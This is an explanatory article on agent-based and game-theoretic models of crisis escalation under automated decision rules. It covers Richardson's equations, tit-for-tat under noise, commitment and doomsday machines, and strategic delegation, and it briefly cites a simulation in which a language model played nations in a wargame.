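# Simulating Crises with Automated Decision Rules: Agent-Based and Game-Theoretic Models of Escalation

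## What is a crisis simulation with automated decision rules?

A crisis simulation with automated decision rules is a mathematical or computer model of a confrontation between states in which at least one side responds by rule, without a person deciding at the time. A decision rule maps what an actor observes to what it does. For example, a rule might be to fire an interceptor when radar reports an incoming missile, or to raise the alert level when the other side raises its own. A programmer can write the rule by hand, or a computer can learn it from data. Researchers use such models to study escalation, the growth of a conflict in intensity or scope. Unlike wargames, in which people make the decisions, these models let a researcher run the same crisis a thousand times with a single number changed.

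Some weapons already follow rules of this kind. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe defences on ships and trailers that find, track and fire at incoming missiles or mortar shells on their own. Crews can set them to fire without human approval, because an attack may leave people too little time to react. At least thirty countries operate air and missile defences with automatic modes. These weapons repeat a programmed action against inanimate targets within narrow limits, so they are much simpler than the armed drones in most escalation scenarios.

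### A meeting of two patrols

Suppose two states, Blue and Red, are in a severe political crisis, and each keeps a swarm of armed drones on patrol along a disputed border. As the swarms pass close to each other, sunlight glints off one of Red's drones, and Blue's software classifies the flash as a rocket flame. Blue's rule is to shoot at the source of any launch within range. Red's rule is to fire two missiles for each one it receives. A minute later most of the drones on both sides are destroyed, and each country's defence minister is reading reports of an attack by the other. The neighbouring swarms, the glint and the split-second reactions come from Altmann and Sauer; the two rules and the ending are invented.

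Turning this story into a model requires choosing who the actors are, what each one observes, and what rule each one follows. If the two swarms are the only actors, the fight ends only when the missiles run out. Adding a government on each side that can order a recall makes the outcome depend on how soon the order arrives. Red detects Blue's missile but not the glint that prompted it, so Red cannot know that Blue fired by mistake. If Red's rule had been to withdraw under fire, the exchange would have ended after one shot.

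Timing can matter as much as the rule. If Blue's software waits five seconds for a second sensor to confirm the launch, the glint passes and nobody fires, but a real missile might have landed in those five seconds. The modeller therefore needs to specify how often the sensors report a harmless flash as a launch (a false alarm) and how often they fail to report a real launch (a missed detection).

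Errors can come from a crew's misunderstanding of a system as well as from its sensors. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre's report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a case from the invasion of Iraq. On 2 April 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery registered a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was in auto-fire mode, so this amounted to an order to fire, and the operator either did not know this or had forgotten it. The battery's missile hit a nearby US Navy fighter and killed the pilot. A model that included an error rate for the radar but not for the crew's understanding of the machine would omit one of the causes of this accident.

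Last, the modeller needs a stopping condition, which can be awkward to specify. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, describes an exchange in February 2018 in which Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then struck the airbase from which the drone had flown. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel hit Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. Russian intervention eventually calmed the situation. People made these decisions, but a modeller would want to reproduce such a sequence, and a model containing only Israel, Iran and Syria could not reproduce how it ended.

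### Four families of model

Action-reaction equations represent each side's hostility or stock of arms as a number that rises in response to the other side's number. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote the best-known pair, for arms races. In a simplified version, Red answers a provocation of size *x* with a response of size *ax*, and Blue answers that with *bax*. The inputs are the two reaction strengths, *a* and *b*, and the size of the first provocation, and the output is the size of each response over time. Whether the responses grow or shrink depends on the product *ab*, the loop gain, which is the factor by which a provocation is multiplied once each side has responded. With illustrative strengths of 1.2 and 1.1, the loop gain is 1.32, and after five rounds the provocation is four times its original size. With 1.2 and 0.8, the loop gain is 0.96, and the responses slowly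 shrink even though one side overreacts every time. Altmann and Sauer mention a commercial example from April 2011, when the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers, each reacting to the other, drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million before one seller intervened.

A crisis can be modelled as a game and solved for its equilibria. The result of each side's choice depends on what the other side chooses. The modeller specifies the players, the options open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of options, which is a number for how much the player values that outcome. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. The output is a list of equilibria, which in the simplest games predicts where rational players end up but not how they get there. In a game about automation, a player can choose a whole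 rule, such as "retaliate whenever the sensors report an attack", instead of a single act.

Probability models of false alarms estimate how often a warning system reports an attack that is not happening, and how often such a report leads to a launch. The inputs are the rate of false alarms, the chance that each successive check fails to catch one, and the length of time at risk. The output is the probability of at least one launch by mistake. If each encounter carries a chance *p* of a mistake, and the encounters are independent, then the chance of at least one mistake in *n* encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an illustrative *p* of one in a million and a million encounters, that chance is about 63 percent. The Patriot's record in Iraq also combines rare mistakes with many encounters. Its batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements, but sixty batteries were operating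 while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon task force quoted by CNAS put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. The formula is less reliable when mistakes are not independent. Scharre points out that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, while thousands of copies of one program may. Failures then come in clusters, and the formula does not estimate how large those clusters are.

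Agent-based models are simulations in which many actors each follow their own rule and the overall result emerges from their interaction. The inputs are a rule for every actor, a starting situation and usually some random draws. The output is a spread of results over many runs. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) built a simulation of eight nations that acted in turns. The same language model, a program that generates text from a prompt, played all eight, and the researchers scored each run for escalation. The method is useful because it can produce results that nobody wrote into any single rule, but when a model has dozens of interacting parts, it is hard to find out which one produced a result.

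### The prisoner's dilemma and the game of chicken

Two small games recur in the study of escalation. The payoffs below are illustrative and rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Blue's payoff comes first in each cell.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side would like to strike while the other holds fire, and each fears being the one that held.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Red holds fire | Red strikes |
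|---|---|---|
| Blue holds fire | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Blue strikes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Red holds fire, Blue gets 4 by striking and 3 by holding. If Red strikes, Blue gets 2 by striking and 1 by holding. Blue does better by striking whatever Red does, and Red faces the same payoffs, so the only equilibrium is for both to strike. Each then gets 2, when each would have gotten 3 if both had held fire.

Chicken takes its name from the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face.

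| Chicken | Red backs down | Red stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Blue backs down | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Blue stands firm | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Chicken differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma only in the order of the two lowest payoffs. In Chicken, a collision is worse than giving way, so the best reply to a firm opponent is to back down. The game has two equilibria in which one side stands firm and the other yields, and the payoffs alone do not determine which side yields.

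The game has a third equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. If the ranks are treated as real quantities, each player stands firm half the time and they collide in one crisis out of four. If the payoff for a collision is changed from 1 to −100 and the other payoffs stay the same, each player stands firm about once in 103 crises and they collide about once in 10,600. The modeller's choice of that one payoff therefore lowers the probability of war by a factor of more than two thousand, and no measurement of a real crisis determines what the payoff should be.

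The choice between the two games also matters for arguments about automation. The Forge, drawing on the political scientist Frank Zagare, argues that if one state believes machines have removed human restraint on the other side, the logic of the prisoner's dilemma may push it to escalate first. That follows if being struck while holding fire is the worst outcome. Between nuclear powers, mutual destruction is at least as likely to be the worst outcome. If it is, the game is chicken, and the same belief is a reason to back down.

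### Fixed and learned rules, one side and two

People write a fixed rule in advance, and it stays the same throughout the crisis. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, note that systems of hand-written if-then rules have worked in aircraft autopilots and nuclear operations for decades. Such systems do well in predictable settings but often badly in new ones, because they can only follow the rules they have. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system had a fixed rule that would pass on launch authority if there were signs of a nuclear attack and the General Staff was silent.

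A learned rule comes from training on data. A modeller can read a fixed rule and trace each simulated shot back to the line that produced it, but usually has to run a learned rule many times, in many situations, to find out what it does. The training data also introduce assumptions. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that any algorithm for recognising a nuclear attack would have to be trained on simulated attacks, because no large set of real ones exists.

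It also matters whether one side or both sides have automated. Altmann and Sauer limit their argument about escalation to the case where both have, and write that the mechanism does not take effect against an adversary without autonomous weapons. This seems right about speed. Suppose a machine responds in one second and a human staff in thirty minutes. Two machines complete 900 rounds in half an hour, while a machine facing people completes one. But the loop gain can exceed 1 in both cases, so a one-sided exchange may still grow, though slowly enough to leave time for a telephone call. A single automated side can also start a fight. Scharre observes that a state that sends a fully autonomous armed drone on patrol before any shooting has begun may have let it decide whether to open hostilities.

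### Inadvertent escalation and "flash war"

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows more severe through steps that neither side intended to have that effect. Strategists often use the term more narrowly. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) defines it as crossing a threshold that one side considers harmless and the other considers significant. Horowitz and his co-authors reserve "accidental" for acts that a state did not mean to commit, such as a malfunction. By these definitions, Blue's shot at the glint was an accident. If Blue had flown its drones ten metres past a line that Red considered important and Blue did not, that would have been inadvertent escalation in the narrow sense.

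This distinction is hard to keep inside a simulation because a rule has no intentions. The modeller can instead list, for each side, the acts that count as serious. Where the two lists differ, escalation can follow even if every sensor and line of code works correctly. Johnson takes three causes of inadvertent escalation from the political scientist Barry Posen, and each corresponds to something the modeller has to specify. The security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations look threatening to another, corresponds to what each side observes. The fog of war corresponds to the source of error, and an offensive military doctrine corresponds to a decision rule.

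"Flash war" refers to the worry that machines on both sides could escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. Scharre compared this risk to stock market crashes in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (*Foreign Policy*, 2018). Trading programs have caused sudden crashes, including the flash crash of 2010, and regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too fast. Battlefields have no equivalent because no authority stands above both armies. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme hypothetical world of border drones and hard-coded red lines, in which one violation triggers a response that crosses a deeper line, and so on.

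There is disagreement about how seriously to take this. Horowitz describes the nuclear version of the worry, in which a state that fears losing a fast conventional war before its leaders can think may adopt riskier postures, such as launch on warning (launching once sensors report an incoming attack, before any weapon lands). He also gives reasons for doubt. Militaries want their systems to work and test them strictly, leaders dislike limiting their own options, and faster detection of a launch could give decision-makers more minutes to think. He says the integration of artificial intelligence into nuclear forces is at too early a stage to assess empirically. Simulations do not fill this gap, because a model of two automated sides begins after both governments have chosen to automate. Horowitz expects that choice to depend on how confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the ability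 to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If he is right, the dangerous kinds of automation are most likely in states that doubt their weapons would survive a first strike.

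## Why do two automatic retaliators fall into a loop?

The simplest automatic retaliator is tit-for-tat, a rule that holds fire in the first round and then copies whatever the other side did in the previous round. Anatol Rapoport submitted it to two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, and it won both. The entries were programs that played the prisoner's dilemma against one another for many rounds. In each round, a player scored 5 for striking an opponent who held fire, 3 if both held fire, 1 if both struck, and 0 for holding fire while being struck.

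Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code of the 63 entries running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the repeats. But Axelrod's programs always made the moves their rules called for. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1 percent chance of being reversed, tit-for-tat dropped from first place to 28th, and an entry that had originally come 47th won. The share of moves on which players cooperated fell from 75 to 65 percent. The researchers concede that the test is a little unfair, because many entrants would have included a way to recover from errors if they had known to expect them.

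### How one mistake spreads

Suppose Blue and Red both play tit-for-tat, moving at the same time, and Blue strikes by mistake in round 10. In round 11 Red copies the strike, while Blue copies Red's restraint and holds fire. In round 12 they swap. They keep alternating strikes until one of them makes another mistake, which may restore peace or leave both sides striking every round.

Suppose each player copies its opponent's previous move but does the opposite with probability *e*, whether because a weapon misfires or a sensor misreads the other side. Blue's move in any round is then a copy of Red's previous move, which was a copy of Blue's move before that, and so on back to the start. Red's move in the same round comes from another chain of copies, which shares no moves with Blue's.

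In either chain, let *q* be the chance that the latest move is a strike. The next move is a strike if the latest was a strike and is copied correctly, or if the latest was a hold and is copied wrongly, so its chance of being a strike is *q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*. Each step therefore multiplies *q* − ½ by 1 − 2*e*. Both players begin by holding fire, so *q* starts at 0, and after *n* rounds *q* = ½ − ½(1 − 2*e*)^*n*. For any error rate above zero and below one, *q* approaches one half. The chains are independent, so in the long run each of the four outcomes (both hold, both strike, only Blue strikes, only Red strikes) occurs a quarter of the time. The average payoff falls from 3 to (3 + 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both players tossed coins.

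Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels in a game with no end. With an error rate of 1 percent, the two sides are at peace in about 26 percent of rounds by round 200, which is close to the long-run limit. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, it takes 2,000 rounds to reach that level. After 20 rounds there is still a 96 percent chance that both sides are holding fire, so a border incident with twenty exchanges of fire would be over long before the limit mattered.

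Simultaneous moves are also an odd assumption for an exchange of fire, in which one side usually shoots and the other replies. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) compares the two arrangements. When two tit-for-tat players take turns, a single mistake makes both strike at every turn. Their copied moves now form one chain instead of two, so over the long run the players spend half their time at peace and half punishing each other. If each pair of consecutive moves counts as a round, as in Neill's scoring, the average payoff falls to about 2.

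### Repairs and what they cost

Molander's remedy is some unconditional generosity. The player leaves a randomly chosen fraction *f* of the strikes it receives unanswered. Too much generosity encourages attack, and the payoffs set the limit. Suppose Blue plays this way and Red strikes once. Red gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round Red holds fire again, and Blue hits back with probability 1 − *f*, which lowers Red's payoff by 3. On average, Red gains nothing from the strike if 3(1 − *f*) is at least 2, so *f* can be at most one third. If Red instead strikes in every round, it gets 5 when Blue forgives and 1 when Blue does not, an average of 1 + 4*f*. That is less than 3 as long as *f* is below one half, so one third is the stricter limit.

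With an error rate of 1 percent, two players who each forgive one strike in three average about 2.97 a round. A mistaken strike leads to three strikes on average, including itself, before the quarrel ends. Against an opponent who never stops striking, a forgiving Blue earns 0.67 a round instead of the 1 it would get by always hitting back, and the attacker earns 2.33 instead of 1. Molander's claim that generosity need not expose a player to exploitation is right in the sense that the attacker would still do better at peace, but this is less reassuring if the attacker is not trying to maximise its score.

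The safe limit of one third also depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for striking a peaceful opponent were 5.5 instead of 5, the limit would fall to one sixth.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached generous tit-for-tat differently in 1992, by simulating a population in which successful rules became more common. The philosopher Patrick Grim recounts that the generous version prevailed there, rather than the strict one, once errors were random. A year later, Nowak and Sigmund proposed another rule in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*. A player repeats its last move if the result was good and switches if it was bad. Two such players return to peace two rounds after a mistake if they move simultaneously, but Neill found that if they take turns, the mistake sends them into a six-turn cycle that never ends. The rule also does too little to punish aggressors. At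 Axelrod's payoffs, an opponent who always strikes averages 3 against it, the same as it would get from peace.

Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player who strikes by mistake accepts one retaliation without replying. Each side then scores 5 in one round and 0 in the other, one point less than the 6 it would have scored in two rounds of peace. *Don't Look Back in Anger*, a study of states with conflicting accounts of their history, points out that models of this kind assume that errors are recognised as errors after they happen. In a crisis, they may not be. The crew of a battery that fired by accident may know it did. But in the example of the two drone swarms, Blue's software mistook a glint of sunlight for a launch. Blue believes Red fired first, so it treats Red's reply as a second attack.

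Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared these three repairs using tournaments, simulated populations and mathematical analysis. The generous version was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, the contrite version did best against players who had, and win-stay, lose-shift was not robust. Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, distinguished two kinds of error. False alarms, which make restraint look like a strike, set off retaliation among players who are easily provoked. Missed detections, which make a strike look like restraint, can end a feud by accident but leave forgiving players open to exploitation. Contrite tit-for-tat was generally among the best performers in his simulations too.

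Other noisy tournaments had similar results. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, held one to look for rules that could beat tit-for-tat. The rules that did well cooperated more than their partners did, and tit-for-tat did rather poorly. Bendor later looked for results that did not depend on which rules entered, and in *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* he found a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit. People respond to noise much as the programs do. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found experimentally that errors reduced cooperation when the partner followed strict tit-for-tat, and that a slightly more generous partner overcame the effect.

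These results don't show that forgiveness is the best rule in general, because a rule's score depends on which other rules it plays against. In Knight and colleagues' larger field of 272 rules, tit-for-tat came 57th without noise and 70th with 1 percent noise. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed Axelrod's first tournament and concluded that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion for winning and the particular payoffs.

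### Graded responses and Richardson's equations

Tit-for-tat returns exactly what it receives, so its loop gain is 1 and a mistake neither grows nor dies away. If both players forgive one strike in three, each returns two thirds of a strike on average, and the expected provocation falls to four ninths of its original size once both have replied. On this view, generosity works because it brings the loop gain below 1. The gain can exceed 1 only if responses can vary in size, as they do in Richardson's equations.

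In their full form, with *x* for Blue's level of arms and *y* for Red's, they give the rate at which each level changes:

d*y*/d*t* = *ax* − *my* + *g*

d*x*/d*t* = *by* − *nx* + *h*

The numbers *a* and *b* measure how strongly Red and Blue react to each other's arms, and *m* and *n* measure restraint, mostly the burden of paying for the arms a state already has. The constants *g* and *h* are grievances, which lead a state to arm even when its rival has no arms.

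If Blue's level stays fixed, Red's settles where *my* = *ax* + *g*, so one extra unit of Blue's arms eventually adds *a*/*m* units to Red's. Likewise, one extra unit of Red's arms adds *b*/*n* units to Blue's. The full loop multiplies an increase by *ab*/*mn*, and the arms levels settle only if this factor is less than 1, which means *mn* must be greater than *ab*. If *ab* is greater, both levels grow without limit. Restraint on one side can make up for strong reactions on the other, because only the products matter.

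The equations are very sensitive near that boundary. Suppose, for illustration, that two identical states have *m* = *n* = 1. If *a* and *b* are 0.9, each side's arms settle at ten times the grievance *g*. At 0.99 they settle at a hundred times *g*, and at 1.01 they never settle. Historical records of arms spending are probably too imprecise to distinguish 0.99 from 1.01, yet the model predicts a stable peace at the first value and an endless arms race at the second.

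### How speed limits human intervention

How far a provocation grows before anyone can stop it depends on both the loop gain and the time each exchange takes. With a gain of 1.1, the provocation reaches ten times its original size after about 24 exchanges, which take 4 minutes at one exchange every 10 seconds and 24 days at one a day. If a person steps in after 10 minutes in the fast case, there have already been 60 exchanges and the provocation has grown about 300 times. If a government takes a week to decide in the slow case, the provocation has not quite doubled.

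These numbers are illustrative, and the outcome depends heavily on the gain:

| Loop gain | Exchanges to reach tenfold | Time at 10 seconds each | Time at one a day | Growth after 10 minutes at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 47 | 8 minutes | 47 days | 19 times |
| 1.1 | 24 | 4 minutes | 24 days | 300 times |
| 1.2 | 13 | 2 minutes | 13 days | 56,000 times |

Raising the gain from 1.05 to 1.2 multiplies the damage at ten minutes by about three thousand, and nobody has measured the gain between two real automated forces. The effect of slowing the loop is easier to predict. With a gain of 1.1 and an exchange every 25 seconds instead of every 10, the person at minute ten would face tenfold growth instead of three-hundredfold. A circuit breaker trips at a set size, so it would stop the fast loop and the slow one at the same size. The same arithmetic applies when the responses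 are increases in alert level instead of shots, except that alert levels have a maximum.

### Two booksellers on Amazon

Both rules behind the Amazon pricing loop of April 2011 are on public record, unlike those of most such loops. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) described how a colleague went to buy the textbook *The Making of a Fly*. Used copies started at $35.54, while the two new copies were listed at $1,730,045.91 and, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011), $2,198,177.95. Eisen tracked the prices daily and worked out the rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

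Each rule makes sense on its own. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* explains that profnath was aiming to be just barely the cheapest. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and needed a margin because it would have to buy one elsewhere if an order came in. Together the rules multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 each day, a loop gain of about 1.268, so it rose by more than a quarter even though profnath undercut bordeebook every time.

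Ten rounds at that gain take bordeebook's price from $2,198,177.95 to almost exactly $23.7 million, where it peaked on 18 April. According to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*, someone at profnath then noticed and cut the price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed to $134.97. The reset lowered the prices but didn't change the gain, so unless a seller also changed its rule, the price would have returned to $23.7 million in 51 days. If the programs had repriced once a second, the same climb would have taken 51 seconds. People had time to step in because the programs repriced only once a day, and even so the correction seems to have come very late. The climb from the price of a used copy to the first price Eisen saw takes about 45 rounds, so if it began near there, nobody at either seller noticed for six weeks.

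The sellers lost nothing, since nobody was going to pay. Two armed forces would have paid for every round.

### A simulated arms race in autonomous weapons

*Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024), a NATO publication, adds budgets, procurement delays, technology and staffing to a 1984 computer version of Richardson's equations. Its system-dynamics model tracks stocks, such as the number of drones each state owns, and the flows that increase or reduce them. Nation A is a rich, established power, while Nation B is poorer and grows faster. B also needs fewer people to operate each autonomous system, which represents its looser ethical standards. Each state estimates the other's arsenal, with an error of up to about 25 percent, and buys enough to keep the margin it wants.

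Wilmes and van Waas ran the model 5,000 times over 30 simulated years, varying the uncertain inputs across their ranges. They counted an arms race whenever a state's defence spending rose by more than 50 percent in five years. Their abstract reports that most runs led to races, but their results show races in about 40 percent of runs, with both sides driving four fifths of those races. Either way, the share depends on the input ranges the researchers chose, some of which were their own estimates, so it is not the probability that two real states will race.

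Races were more common when both states reacted quickly to each other, and the researchers suggest that a third party could help by getting them to wait longer before responding. The link between quick reactions and races probably follows in part from the definition of a race, which sets a minimum speed of escalation. If states respond just as strongly but wait longer, they escalate more slowly and are less likely to reach that minimum.

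They also tested two policies. When both nations agreed that their systems would act only after a human approved, races fell to 29 percent of runs. Nation A then won 12 percent of the races instead of 26 percent, because a limit on autonomy shifts the competition to numbers, where B's smaller crews give it the advantage. When A instead obstructed B by luring away its scientists, blocking its chip imports or turning its public against the programme, races fell to 10 percent and A won most of those. When both sides obstructed each other, no run produced a race. But the researchers left out war, diplomacy, the cost of obstruction and the chance that it fails. They also gave the target no way to take offence, so sabotage was almost bound to look like a good way to keep the peace.

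### What the loops leave out

The worked example above assumes that neither side runs out of missiles. Suppose Blue starts with 500 and fires one, then fires 1.1 times as many in each exchange as in the one before (treating fractions as averages). It runs out after about seven minutes, so the exchange never reaches the three-hundredfold growth at minute ten. Limited stocks cap the exchange, but only after each side has fired everything it had.

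Physical delay affects the speed of the loop more than decision time does, because software that chooses a target in a millisecond doesn't shorten a missile's flight. Two drone swarms a few kilometres apart might manage an exchange every 10 seconds. Two states that wait for intercontinental missiles to land before replying need about an hour for each exchange, which gives a person time to intervene. Loops are therefore fast when the fighting is at close range or over computer networks, or when a state responds to a warning without waiting for the impact.

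In Richardson's equations, the only brake is a restraint term proportional to a state's own arms. Fear of the outcome would instead change the gain, meaning the size of each retaliation relative to the provocation. A leader who has lost one ship may hit back harder, but the same leader may stop when facing the loss of a city. The gain is then above 1 for small provocations and below 1 for large ones, so the exchange levels off. The gain could also rise with larger provocations, if a state that is losing its weapons decides to use the rest while it can. A modeller can write either pattern into the rule, and that choice determines whether the simulated exchange levels off.

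These models leave out opponents who change their rules, and that is the hardest omission to repair. Axelrod's entrants could not revise their programs during the tournament, and Richardson's states never revise *a* or *b*. A real adversary that learned that Blue ignores one strike in three might limit itself to strikes it could pass off as mistakes. It might also look at the numbers and stop, as profnath's owner did.

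## When does handing the response to a machine make a threat credible?

A state that expects its adversary to study its rules has a reason to choose them for their effect on the adversary. Blue wants Red to believe that any attack will bring retaliation. But after an attack, Blue's leader may not want to retaliate, because firing back cannot undo the damage and may bring a second, worse attack. If Red knows this, the threat is not credible.

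### Giving up the choice

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up options, because "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He called such a step a commitment, meaning that it removes or penalises a player's own later options so that others believe a threat or promise.

In the game of chicken, Blue can make its threat credible by throwing its steering wheel out of the window while Red is watching. Blue can no longer back down, so Red has to choose between backing down, worth 2 to Red, and a collision, worth 1. Red backs down and Blue gets 4. If both had kept their wheels and chosen at random, Blue would have averaged 2.5. This works only if Red sees Blue throw out the wheel while Red can still steer.

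A calm, sensible driver is at a disadvantage here because everyone expects them to swerve. Schelling made a similar point in *The Art of Commitment*, calling it a paradox of deterrence that a reputation for being rational and in control does not always help. He also did not think a threat had to be certain. In his account, the West stayed out of Hungary in 1956 because the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to react, that Hungary did not seem worth the risk.

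Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme case in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the imaginary Doomsday Machine. Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) describes it as a computer linked to nuclear bombs that could destroy the Earth. It would go off automatically if anyone attacked the United States, and nobody could stop it. Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague, writes in an excerpt published by WTTW that Kahn thought he could design one, and that it would be fairly cheap.

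Kahn did not want anyone to build a Doomsday Machine. According to the Hudson Institute, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident, and controllable, and nobody controls a Doomsday Machine. In a passage that Quotewise's *Herman Kahn* reproduces, he grants that the machine gives deterrence the best chance of working, but he rejects it because a failure would kill too many people and nobody could intervene.

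### The deterrence threshold

Let *G* be what an attacker gains if nobody retaliates, *L* what it loses if someone does, and *p* the chance of retaliation. On average, an attack brings (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. If the attacker gets 0 by leaving things as they are, attacking is a bad bet whenever *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, which rearranges to

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If an attacker gains 1 when the target doesn't retaliate and loses 4 when it does, for example, the attack is deterred when the chance of retaliation is above 20 percent. If the loss is 99, the threshold is 1 percent, and a leader who would retaliate only one time in ten deters the attack without a machine. A machine changes the outcome only when the threshold lies between the leader's chance of retaliating and the machine's.

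Red may also doubt that the machine exists or that Blue has switched it on. Suppose the leader would retaliate 10 percent of the time and the machine 95 percent of the time, and Red thinks there is a chance *b* that the machine is running. Then *p* is 0.95*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*). These illustrative numbers give the smallest *b* that deters:

| Gain *G* | Loss *L* | Threshold | Belief in the machine needed |
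|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 5% | none |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 82% |

A rumour is enough in the second row but not in the last, where the attacker has a lot to gain and little to lose.

The threshold also depends on what Red expects if it does nothing. If Red expects to lose *S* by waiting, perhaps because it is already losing a war, the threshold rises to (*G* + *S*)/(*G* + *L*). With *G* = 1, *L* = 4 and *S* = 2, that is 60 percent. Once *S* reaches *L*, no threat of this size works. A machine that might fire on a false alarm also raises *S*, because Red could be hit even if it waits.

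The formula leaves out Blue's own losses, which were Kahn's objection. If a machine cuts the chance of an attack from 5 percent to 1 percent but raises Blue's loss from an attack from 10 to 100, Blue's expected loss doubles, from 0.5 to 1. One way to reduce that loss is to have the machine retaliate only some of the time, at random. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies games in which a leader commits first and the others observe the commitment perfectly. A leader who can commit to a random mixture of acts always does at least as well as in its best equilibrium of the same game without commitment, while a leader limited to one fixed act may do worse. If a 20 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter Red, a machine that retaliates a quarter of the time deters as well as one that always does, and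 if deterrence fails, there is a three in four chance that it won't fire. For this to work, Red would have to trust that the machine followed those odds.

Machines can change *G* and *L* as well as *p*. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, uses a game in which major powers confront each other over a third country. It concludes that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving an attacker's prospects, lowering the economic costs of fighting and increasing the political benefits, though none of these effects is guaranteed. In the formula, if robots cut the attacker's loss from 4 to 2, the threshold rises from 20 to 33 percent. The dissertation recommends that the United States use the technology to improve its chances of winning and lower the cost of mobilising, which would make its promise to defend the third country more credible. Making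 the fighting cheaper would not, on its own, help that promise as much.

*Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that a strong state can use autonomous weapons to threaten a weak one credibly without stationing its own troops in danger. It also concludes that such weapons change little between states that can hurt each other badly, where a credible signal still has to put people at risk. This seems right for ordinary drones, because they protect their owner's soldiers but not its cities.

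### Machines the attacker cannot see

Economists study a related problem called strategic delegation, in which a player hands a decision to an agent or machine to change how an opponent behaves. The agent is usually a manager with a contract. Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai showed in 1991 that if everyone can see the contracts, players who act through agents can reach cooperative outcomes that they could not reach by playing for themselves. For instance, an owner might pay a manager a bonus only if the firm earns its agreed share of the market. If a rival takes some of that share, the manager loses the bonus and has nothing more to lose by retaliating, and a rival who has read the contract knows this. The program in an automated launch system works like such a contract, except that it sets the response directly instead of through a bonus.

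Michael Katz examined contracts that rivals cannot see, also in 1991. An owner can privately write whatever contract suits it, and its rivals will expect that, so delegation often changes nothing unless there is some conflict between owner and agent. The same reasoning applies to a secret doomsday machine whose owner, Blue, does not really want to retaliate. Red cannot tell whether the machine exists, so building it does not change what Red does. It only costs money and, if Red attacks, starts a war that Blue's leader would have avoided. Blue therefore does not build it, and Red, expecting this, attacks. Announcing a machine does not help, because Blue would make the same announcement without one.

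Kyle Bagwell found in 1995 that even slightly imperfect observation can destroy the value of commitment. Suppose Blue loses 1 by building the machine, 10 if an attack goes unanswered, and 50 if the machine answers an attack. If Red can see perfectly, Blue builds the machine, Red holds back, and Blue loses 1 instead of 10. Now suppose Red's spies are wrong 1 percent of the time. If Red is certain that Blue has built the machine, it will dismiss any contrary report as a mistake and hold back whatever the spies report. Blue then does better by not building, so there is no equilibrium in which Blue builds for certain. If neither side randomises, the only equilibrium is for Blue to build nothing and Red to attack, which is the same outcome as if Red had no spies.

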